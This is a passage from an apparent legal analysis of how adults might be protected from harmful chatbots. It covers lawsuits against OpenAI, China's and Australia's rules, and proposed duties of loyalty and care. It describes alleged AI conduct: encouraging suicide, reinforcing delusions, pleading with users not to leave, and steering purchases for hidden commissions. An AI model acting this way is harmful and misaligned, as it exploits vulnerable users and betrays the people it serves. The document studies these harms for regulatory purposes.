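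A 2026 ruling in Bouck v. Meta gives claimants some support. According to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the case involved advertisements whose text and images Meta's AI tools had allegedly generated. The court considered these allegations stronger than those in an earlier case over advertisements on Meta's services. The ruling was not about a chatbot, and a higher court could disagree with it.

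### Terms of use and warnings

OpenAI used its terms of use as a defence when it answered the Raine family's suit in November 2025. It argued that Adam Raine had broken rules against using ChatGPT for self-harm and bypassing its safeguards, and that users agree not to rely on its output as their only source of truth. The same rules apply to adults, who can't argue that they were too young to agree to them.

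Terms like these are still an incomplete defence. A company can foresee that people in despair will talk about suicide even if the terms forbid it. California also limits the use of contracts to avoid liability, particularly for fraud or deliberate injury, and a disclaimer generally doesn't defeat a strict liability claim by an injured consumer. Adams's estate can also point out that she was not a party to her son's conversations. The terms may matter more if they require private arbitration, where there is no jury and the public may never see the evidence.

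A general notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes may also be too vague to count as a warning about delusions or dependence. McGuireWoods notes that because companies keep updating their software, courts could plausibly require them to keep warning users as evidence of harm accumulates.

Adults have more trouble than children proving that a warning would have helped. Garcia could say that she would have stopped her son from using the app, but an adult user has to show that they would have heeded the warning themselves. Someone who already trusts a chatbot's account of a conspiracy might dismiss a warning, so the claim is stronger if the company should have given one before the delusion developed.

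### Choice and existing illness

Companies will probably argue in most of the adult cases that the user made a free choice or was already ill. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the link between a defendant's conduct and the death, though there are exceptions. In 1988 the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal man had no duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could argue that it owes its users no greater duty than a pastor does. The families could reply that they allege active encouragement as well as a failure to refer someone for help.

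A company can generally be liable for making a user's existing illness worse, even if a healthier user would have been unharmed, but only for the additional harm. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports on a claimant with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. He would have to separate the chatbot's effect from the normal course of his condition, perhaps by comparing his chat logs with his medical records.

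According to his estate's lawyers, Soelberg's mental health began to decline in 2018, several years before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI can use this to argue that his illness caused the deaths. His estate can answer that he spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT in the months before the deaths. A jury could accept parts of both arguments, and California law allows jurors to divide responsibility and reduce the damages.

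Adams's estate also has to explain why OpenAI owed a duty to someone who was not the user. OpenAI is resisting a similar claim over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A duty to warn potential victims would pressure companies to monitor private conversations. A duty not to reinforce obvious delusions would be less intrusive, because the chatbot could respond differently without reporting anyone.

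### What a win would give adults

A successful claimant in these lawsuits could get compensation for a death or serious injury without having to show that the operator broke one of a few specific duties, as a claimant under California's companion chatbot law must. General negligence law could cover a harmful design that no legislature had thought to ban.

Lawsuits can also uncover evidence. The lawyers in the original California cases expected to question at least 20 company employees and collect terabytes of records. The testimony and records might show whether OpenAI rewarded ChatGPT for prolonging conversations. If the cases settle first, as Garcia did, much of this evidence may remain secret.

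Courts can order a company to take action as well as pay damages. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked for about three weeks, after his former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the court planned to consider a longer order in May. The order was an emergency measure, not a finding that OpenAI was liable.

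Cost is less of an obstacle to suing over the most serious injuries, because firms such as Hagens Berman charge a fee only if they win. But this gives lawyers little reason to take small claims, so an adult who lost an evening's sleep or bought the wrong mattress is unlikely to find a lawyer.

### The suicide and delusion situations

In the suicide situation, the user could sue if they survived with an injury, and close relatives could sue if the user died. Negligence is probably the safest claim because it does not depend on whether the assistant is a product. The claimants would have a stronger case if they argued that the assistant lacked safeguards, such as a way to stop or redirect the conversation, because a claim about the encouragement alone would invite the First Amendment defence. They would also have to show that the user would probably not have attempted suicide without the assistant's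 influence, which is difficult if the user was already in despair. In the Raine case, OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. The company here would have a much weaker defence if its assistant had encouraged the user repeatedly and seldom mentioned help.

In the delusion situation, a design claim can cover all the weeks of conversation, whereas many of the other laws depend on a particular message or purchase. The user could argue that the assistant's memory and its tendency to agree together strengthened the false belief, and that a less agreeable version would have been safer. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of two chatbots offers limited support. To recover damages, the user would need evidence of a psychiatric injury or another serious loss, because a mistaken belief that the neighbours are spying is not enough. If the user attacked the neighbours,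 the neighbours might also sue the company, but like Adams's estate they would have to prove that it owed them a duty.

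## Rules on human-like chatbots in China and Australia

China and Australia both have laws that address emotional dependence on chatbots. China's rules protect users of any age and come closer than any Western law to forbidding a companion app from pleading with an adult who wants to leave. Australia's rule on emotional dependence protects only children, but its new online-safety law protects adults from chatbots that encourage suicide.

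### The services China's measures cover

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. On 10 April, it and four other government bodies issued the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services* (2026), which took effect on 15 July.

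The final Measures apply to services that use AI to imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style, and that offer continuing emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. This definition is narrower than the draft's, which didn't require the interaction to be continuing. *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that emotional interaction includes care, companionship and support, and that the exemptions include work assistants and services for education or scientific research.

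China's rules would clearly cover a companion app such as Replika if it operated there. A general assistant that also consoles users is harder to classify, as it is under New York's law, and the exemption for work assistants might apply to it.

### Manipulation, dependence and leaving

The draft had specific rules on most of the techniques that worry researchers.

| Subject | What the December 2025 draft required | Users protected |
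|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | No emotional manipulation that harms mental health; no "emotional traps" or algorithmic manipulation that lead users into unreasonable decisions | All |
| Dependence | Detect signs of dependence and intervene; do not make addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal | All |
| Reminders | Tell users they are talking to AI; prompt them to pause after two hours of continuous use | All |
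| Crisis | A human takes over if a user explicitly talks of carrying out suicide or self-harm, and the provider alerts a guardian or emergency contact | All, but providers must collect contact details only from minors and older people |
| Leaving | Offer an easy way out of emotional companionship services, and stop promptly when the user asks | All |
| Imitating relatives | Do not simulate an older user's family members | Older people |

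The agencies revised this text before issuing it but kept its general approach. According to IAPP, the final Measures require providers to detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and curb addictive use. They also prohibit providers from training AI models on sensitive personal data from these conversations. A guide to the final text by the law firm Latham & Watkins covers further rules for minors and the elderly.

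The draft listed forms of manipulation but did not define the word. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) highlights the bans on emotional manipulation, algorithmic manipulation and inducing unreasonable decisions. The ban on inducing unreasonable decisions has no threshold of significant harm, unlike the EU's ban on manipulation, and does not mention purchases, so it could apply to a chatbot that persuades a lonely man to stop seeing his friends. But the draft did not explain what makes a decision unreasonable, and adults are normally free to make unreasonable decisions.

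Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, identify the main target of the final Measures as "anthropomorphic inducement", meaning the influence a system gains by seeming human. The concept is useful because it explains why a plea from a companion app affects people more than the same words in a pop-up window, but companies cannot use it to determine how much warmth is too much.

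The draft's rule on leaving was much clearer. It let users end the interaction with a button or a key phrase and barred providers from obstructing them. A regulator can test this quickly by saying goodbye to the chatbot and reading the reply, as De Freitas and colleagues did in their audit. The two-hour reminder was equally easy to check and more frequent than New York's three-hourly notices, but users can dismiss a reminder and carry on.

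Human takeover went further than the crisis referrals that American states require. A person may notice things that would be missed if the user received only an automatic message with a helpline number. But human takeover is expensive, and a user who believed the conversation was private might be alarmed to find a stranger in it. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports heated discussion of the draft among China's AI community, including criticism that companies would find it very hard to comply.

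### Enforcement and political control

The Cyberspace Administration oversees compliance with the Measures. The draft relied on penalties in existing laws where they applied. Otherwise, officials could warn a provider, order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Providers also had to submit a safety assessment once they had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Officials could therefore act on a poor design without proving that it had harmed anyone.

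The draft allowed users to complain but gave them no specific right to compensation. It listed the Civil Code, which governs private claims, first among the laws it was based on. The final Measures instead list the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and the protection of minors online. A user may still be able to sue under general law, but the Measures are mainly for officials to enforce.

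Protecting users is only one aim of China's rules. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists the healthy development of the industry, national security and the public interest alongside people's legitimate rights. One article of the draft banned emotional manipulation along with content that endangers national security, damages the nation's honour or spreads rumours that disrupt the social order. The draft also required providers to train their models on data consistent with "core socialist values".

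A provider might therefore have to stop its chatbot from exploiting a user's loneliness and also from frankly discussing the user's political grievances. If a law against manipulation is meant to let adults make up their own minds, the second duty undermines the first. A company that has to look for signs of dependence must also analyse intimate conversations. This would raise privacy concerns anywhere, but they are more serious in a country where the chatbot regulator also censors political speech.

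### The case for China's rules, and the objections

Supporters say the technology has spread faster than protection against it. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) cites growing emotional dependence and information-security risks. In *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026), the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily presents the Measures as a way to promote the industry as well as regulate it. The best argument for the Measures is probably that they require precautions before anyone is hurt, whereas an American family has to wait for a death or serious injury and then spend years in court.

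The Chinese academics Dong and Wang (2026) argue in a Sun Yat-sen University journal that the final Measures define key concepts poorly and do not make clear which companies in the supply chain they regulate. Their most important objection for adults is that the Measures use a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups and leave out mental state. A healthy 70-year-old may therefore get extra protection that a 30-year-old with psychosis does not. Dong and Wang propose adding mental state to the criteria and requiring a risk assessment before launch.

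Their proposal would direct help to the people who need it most, but providers would have to infer from users' messages who is mentally ill. The exit rule avoids this problem because it applies to everyone equally. Other countries could adopt rules like this one, which forbid a particular technique, more easily than the rest of the Chinese approach, because such rules require neither political censorship nor a diagnosis.

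### Australia's existing codes

Cyber Daily's *AI giants face fines of $49.5m if tech isn't child-safe* (2026) quotes Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, as saying that makers of companion chatbots develop them "with emotional manipulation in mind" and that the chatbots always affirm the user. Her description would apply equally well to adults, but the rules she enforces are about children.

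On 9 September 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner registered six industry codes under the Online Safety Act 2021. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025), the codes aim to protect children from lawful but age-inappropriate content, including content from companion chatbots, and a company that breaks them can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. Since March 2026, providers of companion chatbots that can produce sexual content, or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, have had to keep that content from children, using age checks where the risk is high.

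The Commissioner can also put pressure on the businesses that distribute a chatbot. iDrop News' *Australia Is Taking Its Teen Social Media Ban to the Next Level* quotes her office as threatening action against search engines and app stores if a service does not comply. This could work against a small foreign company that ignores fines. The same article mentions reports of children as young as ten talking to chatbots for up to six hours a day. The codes mainly affect adults by requiring them to prove their age, after which the chatbot can talk to them as it did before.

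### The Digital Duty of Care

Australia's Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill on 25 November 2026. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports that the Senate passed it by 36 votes to 23 and the House of Representatives by 97 to 43. Under the Australian Government's September exposure draft of the Bill (2026), the duty would begin 12 months after Royal Assent, in late 2027 at the earliest, and most existing content codes and standards would then end. The opposition has promised to repeal the law if it wins the election due in 2028.

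According to the Australian government's consultation paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), the Online Safety Act already treats many chatbots as "designated internet services", a broad category that includes general websites and apps. Australian law does not have the UK's problem with standalone chatbots, because it makes no difference whether a chatbot searches the web or lets users share its replies.

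The exposure draft required providers to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable", taking account of the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of prevention and the effect on privacy. They had to protect everyone from "seriously harmful" material and conduct, which included encouraging someone to consider suicide or to harm themselves. The draft did not require that anyone intended this encouragement, and it stated that harm could come from conduct by something other than a user. An adult encouraged by a chatbot to die by suicide would therefore have clearer protection than under the UK Act, where the chatbot's words may not be illegal unless a person had a guilty state of mind.

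An exception covered lawful private communications "solely between consenting adults", but a chatbot company could not easily rely on it because a chatbot is not an adult.

A separate list applied only to children, and the House added emotional dependence to it on 28 October. The independent MP Kate Chaney proposed the amendment, and the government accepted it after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed alarm about people who call a chatbot their best friend. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) quotes the wording, which covers chatbot behaviour that "simulates emotional intimacy" and also leads a child to depend on the chatbot instead of other people. Both elements are necessary, so a chatbot may be affectionate with a child if it does not encourage such dependence. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot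 restrictions* notes that the amendment does not stop children from using chatbots.

To win the Greens' support in the Senate, the government also raised the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue and let users sue. Matthew Taylor (2026) reports in *Digital duty of care laws* that people could claim damages for recognised psychological harm linked to addictive features or harmful content. Neither Ofcom nor the Cyberspace Administration offers this remedy. However, a claimant must show that the company broke its duty, and the duty protects adults from much less than it does children.

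The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law "a blank check for political censorship", and the US ambassador objected that vague harms and huge penalties would lead platforms to remove lawful speech. The exposure draft partly supports these objections, because it let a minister add any material or conduct that the minister was satisfied might cause serious harm. The Bill that reached the Senate contained exclusions, including those for public-interest, public-health and religious material discussed in the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report (2026). The censorship objection is also weak against the dependence rule, because that rule restricts how a product treats a child and does not limit what people can publish.

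### What is left for Australian adults

An adult who becomes dependent on a companion app might still benefit from the rules on risk assessment. The exposure draft required a provider to assess "all reasonably foreseeable risks" and take effective measures in response. The law firm Mallesons points out in *Digital Duty of Care* that this assessment covers more risks than the provider's duty does. A company would struggle to argue that delusions and suicide are unforeseeable risks, because they have already led to so many lawsuits.

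UTS (2026), an Australian university, accepts that the obligation could conceivably extend to any type of risk, but sees little to suggest that it will cover risks to democracy or elections in practice, because the Bill defines a safe environment in terms of harmful content and conduct. The same reasoning would weaken an adult's argument that the obligation covers dependence, though by less, since psychological harm to a user is closer to what the law is about.

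The minister could do more without a new Act. The exposure draft allowed the minister to require tools that let users of any age control a service's design features. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that the law as passed will let users opt out of algorithmic feeds. A similar tool could let users switch off chatbot messages urging them to stay, if such messages count as a design feature.

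Australian consumer law also bans misleading or deceptive conduct in trade, whether or not the company intended to mislead. A customer could use it to recover money spent because of a chatbot's false claim, but generally not damages for personal injury.

### The goodbye and delusion situations

The user in the goodbye situation would have a good complaint in China. The companion app offers continuing emotional interaction, and telling someone that it is unkind to leave obstructs an exit in the ordinary sense. Under the rule as drafted, nobody would have to prove a purchase, an injury or even that the user stayed. The provider might reply that "goodnight" is a pleasantry, not a request to stop, but that argument would be weak if the chatbot had responded by urging the user to stay. The likely result is an order to change the app, with no payment to the user. The two-hour reminder, like New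 York's notices, would probably come too late to help.

In Australia, the same reply could count as encouraging dependence if an app sent it to a 15-year-old, particularly if it did so every night. If the app sent it to an adult, it would be neither seriously harmful conduct nor the cause of a recognised psychological injury. The adult's protection would depend on the provider removing the pleas because of its risk assessment, or on the minister requiring an off switch.

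The delusion situation is difficult under both laws. In China, the assistant may be exempt if it is a general-purpose tool. Even if the Measures apply, a system designed to detect distress may miss a user who is delighted because they believe they have made a world-changing discovery. The ban on inducing unreasonable decisions would fit better once the user acted on the belief, for example by giving up a job. If the user believed that the government was suppressing the discovery, the provider's political duties might lead it to end the conversation sooner, though for the state's benefit rather than the user's.

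In Australia, the list of seriously harmful conduct does not include agreeing with a user that the neighbours are spies. The duty would clearly apply if the assistant then encouraged self-harm or an attack on the neighbours. Before that point, the user's best argument is that the company foresaw the risk of reinforcing delusions and took no effective measures against it. If a court accepted that argument and the user had developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result, the user could win compensation under the new right to sue.

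## Proposals for duties of loyalty, care and safety testing

Lawyers and legislators have proposed three ways to protect adults from manipulation that is now mostly lawful. A duty of loyalty would forbid a company to use a chatbot against the interests of people who trust it. A duty of care or product liability would make companies pay for injuries, and some versions would also make them test for risks. A legal right to freedom of thought would protect people's judgement directly. The duty of loyalty would add most in the goodbye and shopping situations, because a company could breach it without causing injury or financial loss. By December 2026, no UK or US statute had established any of these protections for chatbots in general.

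### A duty of loyalty

The law requires a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, to act in another person's interests. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, Balkin (2014) proposed a version of this duty for online companies that people trust with sensitive information. These "information fiduciaries" could not use that information against users, even if they had never promised not to. Balkin later presented the idea as an answer to business models that encourage companies to "surveil, addict, and manipulate" people.

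A duty that covers only the use of data might not apply to a companion app that sends every user the same plea to stay. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog (2022) propose a duty that would also cover the design of digital tools. It would arise when a company invites trust and controls what people experience online, and people make themselves vulnerable by trusting it. The company would have to act in their best interests and could not use its terms of service to escape the duty.

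Loyalty can also mean obedience. A lawyer generally has to follow a client's instructions, even mistaken ones, whereas a trustee can refuse a teenager's request to spend an inheritance on a sports car. Richards and Hartzog prefer the trustee's kind of loyalty because online companies can easily manufacture consent. But they limit this loyalty to what people have entrusted to the service. A dating app would have to consider the relationships its users are looking for, but not unrelated matters such as their dental hygiene.

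The duty would probably forbid the companion app's plea in the goodbye situation, because the user wants to sleep, the company benefits from longer conversations, and the app puts the company's interest first. Nobody would have to identify a transactional decision or a psychological injury. The company might reply that it gains nothing from an extra hour of chat, but that claim could be checked against its training records.

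The hidden payment in the shopping situation is a clear breach of the duty of loyalty. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), the UK Supreme Court ruled that an agent who had taken a secret €10 million commission on a hotel sale held the money on trust for the buyers. If the same rule applied to an assistant's provider, the mattress buyer could claim the commission without proving a loss.

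Recent work applies the duty specifically to AI. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that the information fiduciary proposal never took hold in law because digital platforms lack features that fiduciary law requires, such as a defined purpose and meaningful delegation by users. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which encourages users to rely on them in this way. Marks would bar kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance. Marks also thinks courts could start applying the duty now by examining how a company markets and designs a system and how people rely on it.

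In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) doubt that courts will impose a duty of loyalty without legislation. They point out that agency law would require users to have direct control over what the AI does, so they want Congress to create the duty. Their proposal is also narrower, applying only when an AI agent acts for a user with delegated authority, starting in sectors such as health and finance. It could stop an AI travel agent from booking an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones. But it would not cover a companion app, and probably not an assistant that only recommends a mattress.

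The US Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would create a similar duty for AI agents that users authorise to act for them on large online platforms. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it is pending before the Commerce Committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill's June draft would forbid an agent to manage a user's purchases or accounts in ways that benefit the agent to the user's detriment. Users could not waive this protection, and the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

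The draft defines the agent as software, which creates a problem because a commission benefits the company, not the software. A hidden commission might still break another of the draft's rules, which forbids agents from acting against a user's reasonable expectations.

### Users and shareholders

The best-known critique is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019). Lina Khan later chaired the FTC. In *Symposium*, a short summary of the article, they argue that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe duties to its shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. As long as advertisers fund the company, it has little incentive to put users first. They also fear that a weak duty would take the place of stronger reforms aimed at the company's business model and market dominance.

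Tuch replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that corporate law would require directors to comply with duties to users. Directors have to keep the company within the law even if breaking it would be more profitable. Large financial companies such as BlackRock already act as fiduciaries for their customers while their directors owe duties to shareholders. Richards and Hartzog add that many laws, including the minimum wage, reduce what shareholders earn. They would put users' interests ahead of shareholders' where the two conflict.

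Tuch's reply seems to answer the legal objection, but not the economic one. A company that profits from disloyalty has a reason to comply as little as it can. This conflict is smaller for a companion app funded by subscriptions, because the user is the paying customer, but it remains, because a user who finds it hard to leave may be more profitable than one who is merely content. The comparison with asset managers is also a little generous. Financial regulators supervise asset managers closely, and many of their clients employ professionals to check their work. A lonely person using an app has neither of these protections.

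### Product liability and the AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, a question American courts are still deciding case by case. In a statement published by Hawley's office, Durbin said that "kids and adults" were turning to chatbots designed to protect companies' profits rather than users' safety.

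PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* says the bill of that name would make a developer liable if it failed to take reasonable care in design, failed to give adequate instructions or warnings, broke an express warranty, or sold a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue, even over harm that occurred before the law passed. The bill would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

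These rules would mainly help in situations involving suicide or delusion. But the bill's definition of harm also includes emotional distress and distortion of a person's behaviour that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, which comes unusually close to naming manipulation. One guilt-inducing goodnight message would probably not meet that standard, though months of them might.

The AI LEAD Act has made little visible progress. PolicyRisk lists it as introduced, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated in June, listed only one of the AI bills it follows as enacted, a law on intimate images. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January 2027. Durbin is retiring, so another senator would have to join Hawley in reviving it.

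*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a newer American model law, goes further and would make a provider liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. Two members of Congress introduced a federal version in July, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that helped write the model law.

The model law would also protect adults who have suffered no injury. A provider could not use someone's messages to choose which products to advertise to them. The mattress recommendation might break this rule, because the seller paid for it and the assistant chose it in response to the user's request. A provider also could not build an emotional profile of a user beyond what the user's request required, so a companion app could not track a user's loneliness to time its pleas. Users could sue for $5,000 per violation. The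 duty to switch off features that create an unreasonable risk of emotional dependence would apply only to users under 18.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological damage. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It could help an adult with a psychiatric injury, but not someone who only lost a night's sleep or was manipulated into changing their vote.

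### Testing chatbots like goods

Some British politicians want companies to establish that a chatbot is safe before they sell it, as manufacturers do with electrical goods. Dame Caroline Dinenage and Baroness Kidron made versions of this argument in the debates on the Crime and Policing Bill.

Testing for manipulation is feasible. A laboratory could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' audit, or have a simulated user describe a delusion over several weeks of messages. The tests would have to continue after release, because a company can change a chatbot overnight. The model American law requires providers to assess the risks of emotional dependence and compulsive use, and to publish information about the results at least every quarter. This duty would cover adult users as well as children.

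The UK's *Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025* lets ministers make safety rules for products, but it defines a product as a tangible item. A chatbot used in a browser is not tangible, and it is not part of the user's laptop. A talking toy is different because the software comes inside a physical object. The same model could therefore face product-safety rules in a toy but not in a browser. In an answer published as Parallel Parliament's *Toys and Games* (2025), the minister Baroness Jones said that regulators were examining AI in toys and other consumer products, and that the new powers would help the rules keep up with technology.

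When peers debated the Bill that became the 2025 Act, Lord Holmes asked for clearer information about AI products, but the standards he suggested concerned their use of power, water and computing, not their influence on people (Parallel Parliament's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill [HL] Debate* (2024)). The government has since consulted on a new product-safety framework, according to a consultation form published by CTSI, the professional body for trading standards officers. Regulations under the Act could not cover browser chatbots unless Parliament changed its definition of a product.

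Ministers have been reluctant to accept that there is a general gap. In December 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that existing regulation covers AI sector by sector, and asked them to point out gaps in the Online Safety Act (Hersey, 2025, *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps*). The planned extension of that Act would fill only the gap for illegal content.

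### A right to freedom of thought

Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already protect freedom of thought. Governments can sometimes restrict how people express their beliefs, but the protection for thought itself is absolute. Courts have rarely had to decide what would violate this right.

The legal scholars Jan-Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued in 2014 that the law protects bodies much better than minds. They proposed a right to mental self-determination and a new criminal offence for severe interference with another person's mind. They distinguished direct interference, such as secretly drugging someone, from influence that the person perceives and can think about. A chatbot's words are the second kind, so the proposal is harder to apply to them.

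A 2021 report by Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, gives courts more guidance. Shaheed wrote that the right to freedom of thought includes not having one's thoughts impermissibly altered. He suggested considering whether the person consented, whether the influence was concealed, how unequal the parties' power was, and whether harm resulted. If the shopping assistant had a hidden commission, both concealment and unequal power would count against it. The companion app's plea is not concealed, so a claim about it would depend more on unequal power.

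This right could cover cases that are hard to bring under the other proposals. In the politics situation, a voter would not need to show an injury, a purchase or a profit for the company. If the assistant had secretly aimed to change votes, the voter would have a serious claim. An assistant that only got the facts wrong has probably not violated anyone's freedom of thought.

The Convention binds governments, so a British user could not sue a chatbot company directly under Article 9. But UK courts can develop private law in the light of Convention rights. In 2004 the House of Lords did this for privacy when Naomi Campbell sued the *Daily Mirror* over reports of her treatment for drug addiction. A court could develop a claim for manipulation in a similar way, but it would have less precedent to build on than the Lords had in Campbell's case, because the law of confidence already protected private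 information.

The European Court of Human Rights has distinguished proper from improper influence in cases about religious conversion. In *Kokkinakis v Greece* (1993), it distinguished sharing one's faith from putting improper pressure on people in distress or need. In *Larissis v Greece* (1998), it accepted that Greece could punish air force officers for trying to convert their subordinates, who might find it hard to withdraw from the conversation, but not for trying to convert civilians. Both cases concerned the preacher's rights, but the court judged influence by the relationship and the pressure, without deciding whether the religious message was true.

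### Paternalism towards competent adults

A duty to serve adults' best interests could let a company or a judge decide what is good for them. Richards and Hartzog accept that every duty of loyalty is somewhat paternalistic. But they argue that the duty would seldom override anyone's considered wishes, because few people form detailed wishes about what companies do with their data. They add that it covers only what people have entrusted to a service.

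That limit works well for a dating app but badly for a companion app, because users may confide almost everything to it. A company with a duty to promote their well-being might have its chatbot nag them about drinking or tell them to phone their mother. Simply banning conflicts of interest would intrude less. The company could not make the app plead with users to keep talking in order to profit from longer conversations, but adults could still choose to talk all night or ask the app to plead with them.

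Product liability could also restrict adults' choices by making companies afraid to let their chatbots discuss suicide. Liability for carelessness carries less of this risk than liability for every injury, because it takes a company's reasonable precautions into account. A right to freedom of thought is in principle the least paternalistic of the three, because it is meant to protect people's own judgement rather than their welfare. But a court would still have to decide whether a choice that someone defends as their own was really theirs.

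### Free speech

Balkin designed his proposal partly to survive challenges under the First Amendment. A lawyer who uses a client's secrets for personal gain can't normally claim free speech as a defense, even though a stranger who had learned the same facts might. If a chatbot company had a similar relationship with its users, it could owe them similar duties. Khan and Pozen think this approach probably wouldn't help the proposal survive under the present Supreme Court. Their view has some support from a 2018 decision in which the court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection.

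A rule against secret commissions would probably survive a free-speech challenge, because it regulates a conflict of interest in a sale. A ban on chatbots pleading with users is more vulnerable, because it restricts particular words. A duty to be accurate about election candidates would be the hardest to defend.

In Europe, governments can restrict speech to protect other people's rights if the restriction is proportionate. A broad right to freedom of thought would upset that balance because the right is absolute, so a court could not excuse a violation on the grounds that the speech was valuable. Judges would therefore have good reason to reserve the right for extreme cases, and it would not cover most of what companion apps do.

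### Telling bad influence from good advice

Critics can fairly ask how a court would distinguish manipulation from a friend saying "don't go yet" or a good doctor frightening a patient into giving up smoking. Richards and Hartzog reply that negligence was once just as vague, and that judges clarified it case by case. They also see an advantage in some vagueness, because companies that don't know exactly where the line is may stay further from it.

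The comparison with negligence is only partly convincing. Accidents produce many lawsuits because victims know they are hurt. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users can't see disloyal steering and usually lose little from it, so few would sue, and the law might stay vague for a long time. They would therefore not rely on private lawsuits alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a moral right not to be manipulated, but warns that a general legal right could be too vague and too broad. He thinks legislators should probably begin by prohibiting particular practices.

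A duty of loyalty makes one part of the problem easier, because a court can ask whom the influence served. Payment records can prove, for example, that a company earned a commission. An investigator could also test an assistant on the same request with and without a payment from a seller and compare the answers. The Loyal Agents Initiative's *Loyal Agent Evals* includes tests of whether such payments sway an AI agent's choice.

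This method is much less useful when nobody clearly profits. When an assistant confirms a delusion, that may help the company keep a customer, or the assistant may only have learned that people like agreement. In that case a duty of care works better, because a court can ask whether the company took reasonable precautions against a known danger without deciding whose interests the assistant served.
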